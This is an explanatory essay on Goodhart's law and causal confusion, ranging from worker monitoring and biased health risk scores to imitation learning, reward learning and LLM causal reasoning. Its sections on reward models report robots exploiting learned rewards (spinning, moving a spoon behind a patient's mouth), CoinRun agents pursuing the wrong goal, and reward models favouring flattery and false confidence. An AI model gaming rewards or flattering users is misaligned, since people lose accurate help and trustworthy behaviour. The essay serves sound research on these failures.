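The reporters, Kantor and Sundaram, describe a finance executive, Carol Kraemer, who took a job at $200 an hour. Her employer paid her only for minutes when its software detected active work. The software did not register time she spent reading printouts or doing calculations on paper, and she needed approval to claim that time separately. Someone paid this way has a reason to think at the keyboard, whether or not she thinks best there. In Marketplace's *Some employers are using software to remotely monitor worker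 productivity* (2022), Kantor said that "the measurements are wrong".

These cases show that activity scores can miss real work even when nobody games them. They don't show whether the companies produced more or less after introducing the scores.

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, looked at performance more directly. Ravid, White and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, combined 94 samples with 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but they found that it increases stress. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction*, used 70 samples and found a correlation of −0.01 between monitoring and performance. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress and 0.09 with counterproductive behaviour, such as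 deliberately working slowly. Both of these correlations are small, and 0.11 accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in stress. The two analyses probably share many of the same studies, so the second is only a partial check on the first.

An average close to zero can hide both benefits and harms. Electronic monitoring includes cameras, call recordings and keystroke counts, which could easily have different effects. Siegel and colleagues also point out that field studies were concentrated in call centres, while one laboratory study asked students to put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. In *The Invisible Eye?*, a study based on field data, employees assessed at shorter intervals had better call quality. This is only a correlation, since well-run teams might both assess people more often and handle calls better. But call quality is much closer to a call centre's goal than a keystroke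 count is, so it may be safer to monitor.

Monitoring someone is different from paying her according to the result. Miller and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Timothy Gubler and colleagues as evidence against the plausible idea that rewarding punctuality makes workers more productive.

### AI coding tools

Software companies have long counted their programmers' activity, and AI tools have made that activity much easier to produce. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

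| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. A company that had learned from older records that releases rise in proportion to commits would have expected more than twice as many releases as it got.

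This could happen without anyone gaming the metric. Demirer and colleagues attribute it to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review code and prepare it for launch. The tools changed how many commits it takes to produce a release, so their arrival is a distribution shift for a model trained on the older records.

The number of releases is also a proxy, since each release might now contain more, so the researchers looked at four app marketplaces as well. The number of new apps had grown overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them, and the data are not enough to tell which.

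A second study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed one company that made activity an explicit target. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within a year. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Part of that rise came from company-wide trends. When the researchers compared developers with their own past and with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate was that AI multiplied pull requests by 1.46.

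The study tested whether developers were inflating the number of pull requests. That number hardly changed when the company announced the target, but rose as each developer started using AI. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

This is reasonable evidence against gaming, but lines of code are a poor sign of useful work when AI tools can multiply them by 17 and releases by only 1.3. He et al. acknowledge that none of their checks measures what the added code accomplishes.

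The target also left out code review. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated reviews replaced much of this work. The rate at which developers undid changes did not rise, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Slower damage could still have gone unnoticed.

In the study by Demirer and colleagues, activity and output diverged. In the study by He and colleagues, a targeted activity measure doubled, but the value of the work remains unknown. Neither study tested a pay scheme, so we can't infer from them how far programmers would go to raise a count that determined their salaries.

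### Health cost as a proxy for need

A proxy can also be wrong from the start, before anyone responds to it. Many American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. They choose these patients using commercial risk scores, which are applied to roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used score that measured each patient's need by their predicted health care costs.

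The study covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically for consideration. At that level, Black patients had to be considerably sicker than White patients to get the same score, with an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses compared with 3.8, a difference of 26.3 percent.

The problem was using cost to measure need, not the predictions of cost. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, because Black patients had less access to care. Across the whole sample, spending averaged about $4,400 per chronic illness for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients, though this is a rough comparison that ignores differences in severity and in other kinds of care. A patient who can't get to a doctor costs little, so she is scored as healthy and is less likely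 to be offered help.

More data would have made the score better at predicting cost, and leaving out race would have made no difference because the algorithm didn't use it. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a programme that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

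In a separate experiment, the researchers tested a practical remedy by training new models on the same inputs and changing only the label, the outcome the model learns to predict. The highest-risk group was 14.1 percent Black when the label was total cost and 26.7 percent Black when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The researchers then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess of chronic illnesses among Black patients with the same score by 84 percent.

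Changing the label corrected most of the gap between cost and illness, but it didn't show that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues describe finding the patients who would benefit most as a causal problem, which health systems avoid by assuming that those with the greatest need benefit most. The experiment with reminders for students shows that this assumption can fail.

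### When an imperfect proxy is good enough

A manager who abandons a flawed score still has to decide whom to promote, and her impressions may be less reliable than the score. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model supports using the score in some cases. Let the measure be M = G + noise, where G is the goal. If G and the noise follow bell curves with an average of zero and the same spread, then the expected value of G for a given M is M / 2. A candidate who scores 2 points above average is probably only 1 point above average on the goal, but is still better, on average, than a candidate chosen at random.

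Rare, very large errors weaken this defence, because they can make a score useless for strict selection even when it works for mild selection. Suppose 1,000 workers have outputs spread evenly between 4 and 8 units, and ten otherwise typical workers use a device that moves the mouse all day and logs 5,000 events. Everyone else logs 100 events per unit of output. If the company gives a bonus to the most active half of its staff, their average output will be about 7, compared with 6 for the whole company. If it promotes only the ten most active people, it will promote the ten with the devices, whose average output is 6, no better than choosing at random.

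*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) derives a general version of this result. Normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of Goodhart's law. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

Both calculations assume that people don't react to the score. When they do, the result depends on what the extra activity replaces. Suppose a worker does five useful hours a day and spends the other three idle. An activity score might lead her to fill two of the idle hours with useful work and one with busywork, which would raise her output from 5 units to 7. If she filled all three with busywork, she would log 1,400 events and still produce 5 units. The worker who gave up three useful hours also logs 1,400 events and produces 5 units, so an employer can't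 tell from the score whether it has reduced a worker's output or only filled her idle time. The employer could find out by introducing the score for a random half of its teams and comparing samples of finished work from both halves.

The defence also depends on the alternatives. The cost score was much better than a lottery at finding sick patients. White patients at the 97th percentile had about three times as many chronic illnesses as the average White patient, and Black patients had two and a half times as many as the average Black patient. If a lottery had been the only alternative, Black patients as a group would have been better off with the score, even though it underrated them. But the hospital already had everyone's diagnoses on file, and a model trained on those could do better.

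## Agents that learn from demonstrations and preferences

People usually decide what to do about a risk score, but a program that drives a car or moves a robot arm chooses its own actions. If such an agent has learned a correlate instead of a cause, it may do well on recorded data and fail only when it acts.

### The brake light

The simplest way to train an agent by imitation is supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict an expert's actions from what the expert could see. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the danger with two driving models. One receives a picture of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the model with the covered dashboard drives well, because the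 other has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

An invented example shows why training favours a rule based on the brake light. Suppose a driving log has 100,000 video frames, recorded at ten per second, and the driver brakes 100 times for three seconds each. The light in each frame shows whether she was braking in the previous frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the 200 frames where she starts or stops braking, so it is right in 99.8 percent of frames. A rule based on road hazards that was wrong in 1 percent of frames would score lower.

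On the road, the light comes on only after the model brakes, and the model brakes only after the light comes on. A car that sets off with the light off will never brake. In the log, the causal graph was

light ← earlier braking ← hazard → braking now

Once the model drives, the brake light reflects the model's own earlier braking and no longer indicates a hazard. Including the light in the model's input made the model worse because the light recorded the expert's last action, which predicted her next action better than the road did.

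de Haan and colleagues tested this on two standard control tasks and three Atari games. They gave some models the expert's previous action as an extra input, which in the games was a small number on the screen. All the models had errors close to zero on demonstrations they had not trained on. But those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the extra input lowered the prediction error and also lowered the score in actual play.

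In an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game, a model that received the car's recent path predicted new demonstrations better than a model that didn't. But it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, although the collision counts varied widely. Its better predictions rule out the explanation that it drove worse because the extra input was hard to learn from.

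In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) put the previous action on the screen in 20 Atari games and found this kind of confusion in only a few of them. Their agents learned from recorded games and scores, not by imitation alone, so the two results are compatible.

### A shortage of data or a hidden cause?

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) objects that these failures come from limited data, not from a causal mistake. The log contains 100 frames in which the driver starts to brake while the light is off. If the model could detect hazards perfectly, "brake for hazards" would have no exceptions, and enough such frames would teach it that rule. The paper accepts that a hidden confounder would cause failures even with unlimited data.

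Imperfect vision is enough to create a false cause. Suppose the model's hazard detector is wrong in 1 percent of frames, whether the light is on or off. Among the 97,000 frames with the light off, it will raise an alarm in 99 of the 100 where the driver starts to brake and in 969 of the other 96,900. The driver therefore brakes in only 9 percent of the frames with an alarm and no light. A perfect learner with unlimited data would conclude that the most likely action in those frames is to keep going.

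The objection therefore holds only if the model can detect everything the expert reacted to. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) instead treats the hazard in the brake-light case as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light.

### Learning many policies, then intervening

A developer who suspects that the brake light is the problem can cover it. De Haan and colleagues propose a method for developers who don't know which input is the problem. Each of n inputs either is or isn't a cause of the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. One of their tasks has 14 inputs, which makes 16,384 possible graphs.

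The method trains a single network on all the graphs at once. At each step, a random mask hides some of the inputs, and the network also receives the mask, so it learns a separate policy for each set of visible inputs. The right policy can't be determined from the demonstrations, so the next stage is to intervene, either by running some of the policies and recording the total reward of each, or by asking the expert what she would do in situations where the policies' actions differ most. A linear regression then estimates how much each input helps or hurts, which avoids trying every graph.

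In the two control tasks, the method identified the correct inputs after a few dozen trial runs. Another imitation method needed about 1,500 runs to do as well on one of the tasks. In the Atari games, trial runs also recovered most of the lost performance, but asking the expert questions did not help.

The method requires inputs that correspond to separate things in the world. If every input mixes the light with the pedestrian, no mask can hide one without the other. When the researchers deliberately mixed the inputs of one task, performance fell. Doing the trial runs outside a simulator is also a problem, since some of the policies ignore pedestrians.

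### Treating one's own actions as evidence

A model's past actions can mislead it even when no dashboard displays them. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations* how this can mislead the model when the people who produced the training data knew something it doesn't.

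In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The records show only which box she opened and what was in it, so every opened box in the records contains a prize. Now the model has to choose. It has no information about the location, so it picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice as it would treat the expert's, it will predict a prize with certainty:

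P(prize | open 1) = Σ P(prize | open 1, location) × P(location | open 1) = 1

The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention:

P(prize | do(open 1)) = Σ P(prize | open 1, location) × P(location) = ½

When an expert knows a location that the model doesn't, the expert's choice is evidence about that location. The model's own random choice is not, so it shouldn't change how much weight the model gives to each possible location. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of treating the model's choice as evidence a self-delusion. To avoid it, a model should treat its own actions as interventions and learn only from what happens afterwards.

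A medical chatbot could make the same mistake. Suppose doctors prescribe antibiotics after a test that their notes leave out. A chatbot trained on the notes might suggest antibiotics as a guess and then write the rest of its advice as if a test had confirmed a bacterial infection.

The problem disappears if the input reveals the hidden fact, for example if the notes include the test result. The correct calculation also depends on the causal graph. If somebody put the prize in whichever box the player opened, the choice really would determine its location. Ortega and colleagues show mathematically that the problem exists. Their example of a fast-food chatbot that keeps changing its answers about the menu is imaginary, so it doesn't show how often real language models make the mistake.

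### Rewards learned from comparisons

Demonstrations are hard to provide for some tasks, but people can often say which of two attempts was better. A reward model learns to give each attempt a number r that explains these choices. The usual formula is

P(B preferred to A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Developers then use reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to train an agent to maximize this learned reward.

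In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested learning rewards from preferences on three simulated robot tasks. They generated 52,326 comparisons for each task from a known true reward, so they could check what the reward model had learned.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
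|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward was higher for the worse policies than for the better ones on all three tasks. The agents had therefore succeeded at getting the reward they were trained on, but that reward was wrong.

In the feeding task, the true reward depended on the distance between the spoon and the mouth, but the reward model learned something closer to how far the spoon was in front of the mouth. If d is how far in front it was in centimetres, with negative values behind the mouth, the two rewards are roughly −|d| and −d. They agree on every comparison in which the spoon stays in front of the face, as it nearly always did in the data. With the spoon 20 centimetres behind the mouth, however, the true reward is −20 and the learned reward is +20, higher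 than the 0 for feeding the patient. An agent that maximises the learned reward will therefore try to move the spoon there, which is an example of Goodhart's law at an extreme value.

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Fast movement was slightly correlated with reward in the data, and spinning produced far higher speeds than usual. Performance improved greatly when the researchers removed the inputs that had no effect on the true reward, including speed. This did not help in the feeding task, where the spoon's position does affect the true reward but the model had learned the wrong relationship between the two, so identifying the correct causes is not always enough.

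The reward models' accuracy on new comparisons poorly predicted these failures. When the simulated raters made random errors, accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. Some reward models with 99.5 percent accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5 percent. These were small networks in simulated tasks. But the failure happens because optimisation leads to situations missing from the comparisons, and that doesn't depend on the networks' size.

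### A wrong goal or general incompetence

An agent can learn the wrong goal even if the reward is correct. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere.

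On the new levels, the agents still ran through the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralisation and counted it separately from failures to cope with the new levels, in which an agent dies or gets stuck.

A formal definition of goal misgeneralisation compares two explanations of an agent's behaviour: either it is pursuing some reward, or it is following a fixed rule with no goal. The agent has misgeneralised if it earns little of the intended reward and the goal explanation fits its behaviour better. In a small maze, the calculated probability of a goal was 99.99 percent for a policy that went to where the target used to be, and 7 percent for a policy that got stuck. "Goal" here describes a pattern of behaviour and implies nothing about what the agent wants.

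With the coin in its old position, it was unclear whether the agents were moving right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. The part of the agent that estimates future reward had learned something else, since its estimates were highest just before the wall and the coin made no noticeable difference to them.

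The number of coins collected can be misleading. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59 percent of the test levels, but the coin was often in its path, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent. The trained agent's small advantage may only mean that it avoided monsters better.

### Length, format and flattery

Developers also train chatbots with reward models, which learn from people's comparisons of written answers. People tend to approve of answers that are long, neatly formatted and agreeable. Length could be linked to approval in at least two ways. Raters may like length for its own sake, so that it causes approval without making an answer more useful, or better answers may tend to be longer. The comparisons alone may not show which explanation is right, but researchers can make an answer longer and see how people and reward models respond.

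*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people's preferences with those of reward models for answers altered in this way. The two were fairly close on structure, such as lists, where the gap was smallest, at about 15 percent. The gaps were large for jargon and vague statements, which suggests that the models had learned to reward features that correlated with what people liked.

Later reward models have different biases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using correct answers of about 170 words and longer versions of about 480. An older model favoured the long versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalised length so much that they sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

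In wider tests, all five models gave a wrong answer a higher reward when it was stated bluntly than when it included an admission of uncertainty. Adding such an admission to the correct answer reduced their accuracy by 22.6 percent on average. Training a chatbot on these rewards would encourage it to sound certain.

Fein and colleagues also tried a simple fix. They found the direction in a model's internal representation that separates, for example, long answers from short ones, and removed it. This reduced the biases related to length and uncertainty, but the bias toward agreeing with the user persisted.

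A reward can also come to favor agreement despite explicit instructions against it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward to the judgments of a language model, Gemma, using a readable weight for each quality. Gemma was told to follow the Claude constitution, which discourages flattery, yet the weight on flattery came out positive. The paper's remedy is to forbid positive weights on undesirable qualities. As with the weight on asthma in the pneumonia project, people can correct this mistake because they can see it, but they have to know in advance which sign is wrong.

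### Causal training for reward models

Several methods aim to make a reward model ignore such features altogether. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) states the aim as a condition. If T(z) is the answer as it would have been with length z, the reward r should satisfy

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all lengths z and z′

The phrase "as it would have been" is the difficulty, because cutting an explanation to a third of its length usually removes some of the content, and a reward model's score should reflect that loss.

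*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to list the qualities that ought to matter and to write pairs of answers that differ in only one of them. The language model also writes pairs of equal quality, which the reward model should score as ties. The method raised average accuracy on a standard benchmark by up to 5.4 percent. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates causal from non-causal information inside the reward model. Its rewards for mathematics answers hardly varied with length, whereas other reward models gave longer answers lower scores. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for formatting and punctuation, including line breaks, bold text and exclamation marks, when the model is in use.

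Better scores on a fixed set of answers don't show that such a correction will work in training. Suppose a reward model gives 8 points to a careful answer of 300 words, 7 to an overconfident answer of 100 words and 6 to a cautious answer of 100 words. A penalty of one point per 100 words changes these scores to 5, 6 and 5. The penalty lowers the scores of longer answers more, as intended, but the overconfident answer now scores highest.

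In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a length penalty. The penalty made its answers shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty was responsible. The experiment used one model and four runs at each setting.

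They also prove more generally that, on a fixed set of answers, a successful correction, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all produce the same scores, even for a tester who knows the true quality of every answer. The difference appears only in the answers a chatbot produces after training on the corrected reward. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed reported the evidence needed to rule out both a shift to another bias and an overcorrection. They recommend optimising against the corrected reward and then measuring correctness, confidence and flattery as well as length.

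### Does acting solve the problem?

An agent that learns by acting performs interventions, so it can sometimes discover causes for itself. In the brake light example, a few trial runs with a reward for safe driving would reveal that the learned rule never brakes.

The CoinRun agents also chose their own actions during training. In the 2023 replication, the agent trained for 200 million steps over 100,000 levels and still learned to go right. It could vary its own movements but not the position of the coin. Going right did lead to the reward in those levels, and the agent could take no action that would reveal that this depended on where the coin was.

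Developers could vary the coin's position during training, but they would first have to realise that it mattered. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere. A similar maze task needed much more variation, so a few exceptions won't always be enough.

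Agents may also rarely vary some of the things they control. In *ReCCoVER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) therefore propose testing a trained agent by setting features from outside and comparing the agent with policies that learned without those features. Their example is a medical system that learns to send patients with arm pain to urgent care because arm pain often accompanies heart attacks. Removing arm pain from the inputs would be a mistake, since it matters for patients with an injured arm.

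In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from recorded actions and rewards. It can't intervene during training, so it depends on whatever variation the records contain. Gupta and colleagues built a traffic simulation in which a yellow tile imitated the brake lights of the car ahead. Following the tile was the right action in 98 percent of the data. Agents that could see it needed four times as many training steps to do as well as agents that couldn't. Selecting training examples on which several copies of the model disagreed removed most of this delay. In a racing game, agents trained this way on 70 percent of the data beat ordinary agents trained on all of it. But the method works only if the records include some exceptions to the correlation, as these did by design.

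Acting to maximise a learned reward can worsen the effects of its errors. A chatbot in training produces new answers, but if the reward model judges them, the chatbot learns only which answers that model scores highly. The robots that spun and reached behind the patient's head had also been trained to maximise a learned reward. To correct the reward, people need to judge some of the new behaviour, or at least choose more carefully which behaviours to compare.

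In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) tested a method that asks people about the recorded runs that should reduce the reward model's uncertainty most. In one task, an agent carries a glass of water across a grid containing lava. The water ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops. In direct runs the agent stops at the goal, so a reward model may learn to reward still water. The method raised the average return on this task from 8.7 to 17.7, mainly because fewer runs ended with the wrong goal. Each average covers only five runs, and the researchers describe the statistical evidence for an improvement as not particularly strong.

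## Causal claims made by language models

People also ask chatbots directly what causes what. A false cause the model has learned can then appear in the answer, and readers may act on it.

### Recall and inference

A language model asked whether smoking causes lung cancer can repeat what thousands of texts say. If someone gives it a list of patients and asks whether an unfamiliar drug works, it has to draw a conclusion from evidence. We can't infer much about its ability at the second task from its success at the first. A model shown the painkiller survey would probably answer that headaches lead people to take painkillers, which is sensible but comes from general knowledge. If the survey called its variables X and Y, the right answer would be that the data can't show whether either one causes the other.

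Researchers disguise well-known data to test whether a model can estimate an effect without relying on memory. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) uses a famous American experiment in which job training raised average earnings in 1978 by $1,794, a figure that may appear many times in a model's training data. The researchers resampled the records, renamed the columns and shifted the trained workers' earnings, which moved the true effect by up to twice its original size in either direction. An agent that still answered $1,794 would be repeating the published figure instead of estimating the effect from the altered data.

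*Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) points out that a model that had only memorised facts could still fill in part of a causal graph, because most scientific studies combine known variables with new ones. But models don't extract causal relations from text very reliably. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2026), which used academic writing, the best model had an average F1 score of 0.535, where 1 means finding every relation and inventing none.

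### Early tests of inference

Jin, Liu and colleagues built the Corr2Cause dataset for *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023). Each question describes the correlations among a few variables with names like A, B and C, and asks whether a causal claim follows. Suppose that A correlates with C, B correlates with C, A and B are independent, and there are no hidden variables. Then A must be a cause of C, because the only causal graph that fits is one where A and B both cause C. If A and B were correlated but became independent given C, several graphs would fit and the claim would not follow.

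The 17 language models tested did little better than guessing. Training on similar questions improved their scores, but the improvement did not carry over well to questions with renamed variables or different wording. The models had apparently learned the wording of the questions more than the rules of inference, a shortcut in the sense used for image classifiers.

In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi and colleagues (2024) trained models on statements about invented events, including which came first, and then asked about causes. The models tended to infer that X causes Y if the statements mentioned X before Y. Varying the order of mention removed that cue, but the models still tended to treat the earlier event as the cause of the later one. They did correctly conclude that an event can't cause something that happened before it.

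The models tested in both studies are now outdated, but the designs are still useful because invented events and meaningless names prevent a model from answering by recall.

### Rating a drug that makes no difference

Psychologists study false causal beliefs with the contingency judgment task. Participants see a series of patients, learn whether each took a drug and whether each recovered, and then rate how well the drug works. The contingency is

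ΔP = P(recovery | drug) − P(recovery | no drug)

In a null-contingency series, ΔP is zero.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) gave three models 1,000 such series as written lists of 20 to 100 patients. They asked each model for a number from 0 ("non-effective") to 100 ("totally effective"), with 50 meaning "quite effective", and told it not to explain its answer.

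| Model | Average rating | Ratings of exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.2 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.5 | 12.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.8 | 28.5% |

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in a shorter paper with the same main title. They ran each series ten times and got similar averages of 75.7, 40.5 and 33.1.

Both papers count any rating above 0 as a sign of causal illusion, which is slightly too strict. In the example printed in the 2025 paper, 13 of 26 treated patients recovered, as did 3 of 6 untreated patients. Someone who began with no idea of either recovery rate would estimate the drug's benefit at zero, but with only six untreated patients, the true figure could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower. The scale has no negative ratings for a harmful drug, so if they counted every harmful possibility as 0, their average rating would be about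 8.

That allowance doesn't come close to explaining a rating of 75, and prior knowledge doesn't explain it either. Knowledge that paracetamol lowers fever would be a good reason to give a few dozen records less weight, but the models rated invented drugs no lower than real ones, and if anything slightly higher.

The format may explain part of the result. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid the ends of a scale, and two of the three models had a median rating of 50. A model that reported the recovery rate among treated patients would also answer 50 in the printed example. Because the prompt forbade explanations, the models couldn't write out the two recovery rates before comparing them. A doctor would not normally ask for advice this way. The experiment is good evidence that three models from 2024 gave bad snap judgments, but weaker evidence for the paper's broader suggestion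 that language models reproduce causal language without understanding it.

### Headlines and superstitions

In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) gave the same three models a more natural task, writing headlines for 100 research abstracts. Each abstract described a spurious correlation taken from a website that collects absurd ones. GPT-4o-Mini wrote a causal headline for 35 percent of the abstracts and Gemini for 34 percent. All three models wrote causal headlines more often when the user's request mistakenly described the finding as causal.

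The larger 2024 study, which used 1,000 abstracts, found rates of exaggeration of 35.4 percent for GPT-4o-Mini, 28.9 percent for Gemini and 17.5 percent for Claude. Earlier research had found this exaggeration in 22 percent of press releases written by people. The comparison is rough, because the press releases described real research. A headline such as "How Clean Air in Hilo is Driving Your Craving for Avocado Toast" may also be a joke about the correlation, in which case it is weak evidence of what the model would advise.

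The same study also tested superstitions. One prompt described the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and quoted two believers. One believer's bad luck had come before the mirror broke, and the other's story suggested a more ordinary explanation. The models then rated how likely the outcome was, given the supposed cause. GPT-4o-Mini's average rating was 57 out of 100, Claude's was 27 and Gemini's was 14.

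The correct answer to this question is P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X, but the illusion concerns P(Y|do(X)), the probability of Y if someone makes X happen. Bad luck is common, so many people have it after breaking a mirror even though the mirror didn't cause it. Someone with no superstitions can therefore correctly give an answer well above zero. Only the contingency ratings clearly measure a false belief about causes.

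### Preferring the larger group

In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 people for each of three tasks and compared them with nine models. The newest model was GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and several were much older, so none is among the strongest models as of October 2026.

In one task, participants read about the behaviour of animals from two groups and chose which group they would like a teammate from. The larger group had 18 good acts out of 26 and the smaller had 9 out of 13, the same proportion. People chose the smaller group 46 percent of the time, and the models chose it 15 percent of the time on average. In a similar task with two companies, one had 16 good reports out of 24 and the other had 8 out of 12. People chose the company with fewer reports 40 percent of the time, compared with 31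 percent for the models.

Mai and colleagues take 50 percent as the neutral baseline and treat a preference for the larger group as an illusory link between size and goodness. But equal proportions in two samples don't make the groups equally good bets. If every possible rate of good behaviour is equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior), the expected rate after seeing the sample is

(good acts + 1) / (all acts + 2)

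The estimate is 19/28, or 0.679, for the larger group and 10/15, or 0.667, for the smaller, because the larger sample moves it further from one half. The advantage is tiny, but the task forces a choice, and someone who picked the better bet would choose the larger group every time. The smaller group's rate is also more uncertain, which would put off a cautious person.

A control experiment only partly answers this objection. The researchers changed the larger group's record to 16 good acts out of 24, which made its proportion slightly lower than the smaller group's. The uniform prior now favours the smaller group, yet the four models in this test still mostly chose the larger one. But a moderately stronger prior favours the larger group again, as shown by the last calculation in the table, which assumes that a participant starts out as if she had already seen four good and four bad acts from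 each group.

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| **Original test** | 18 of 26 | 9 of 13 |
| Expected rate, uniform prior | 0.679 | 0.667 |
| Expected rate, stronger prior | 0.647 | 0.619 |
| **Control** | 16 of 24 | 9 of 13 |
| Expected rate, uniform prior | 0.654 | 0.667 |
| Expected rate, stronger prior | 0.625 | 0.619 |

Nobody knows whether the models do anything like this calculation. They may just favour whichever group the text mentions more. But the choices don't show whether the preference is reasonable or an illusion. By this standard, the people, who split almost evenly, were no more rational than the models.

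The third task gives better evidence. In one scenario, an employee notices a jump in emails between her boss and a coworker the day before she is refused a promotion. In the other, the families of three competing builders stay at the same guesthouse, and later all three firms raise their prices. Asked to rate from 1 to 7 how likely the events were to be connected, people averaged 4.34 and the models 5.37.

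The midpoint of 4, labelled "uncertain", is again a doubtful baseline, since it is reasonable to suspect competitors who meet shortly before raising their prices. Comparing versions of the story is more informative. GPT-5.2's average rating was 6.24 for the ambiguous scenarios and 6.98 for versions with direct proof, such as records that the builders had agreed on prices. It was 2.55 when the order of events counted against a connection. The model responded to evidence, but it rated circumstantial evidence almost as highly as proof. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their ratings, but the ratings were still 11 percent higher than people's on average.

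### Causal parrots

These results bear on an older dispute about whether language models reason about causes. In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Zečević and colleagues argue that a model can give correct causal answers because its training text contains correlations between statements of causal facts. On this view, a model that has read many sentences linking altitude to lower temperatures can predict the next such sentence without representing how the atmosphere works.

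Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) found in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* that methods based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right 97 percent of the time about which of two named variables causes the other, better than algorithms that analysed the data. That result doesn't refute the parrot argument, because the models worked from the variables' names, which is where recall helps most. The models also did well on some questions written after their training data ended, but new questions can still concern familiar facts.

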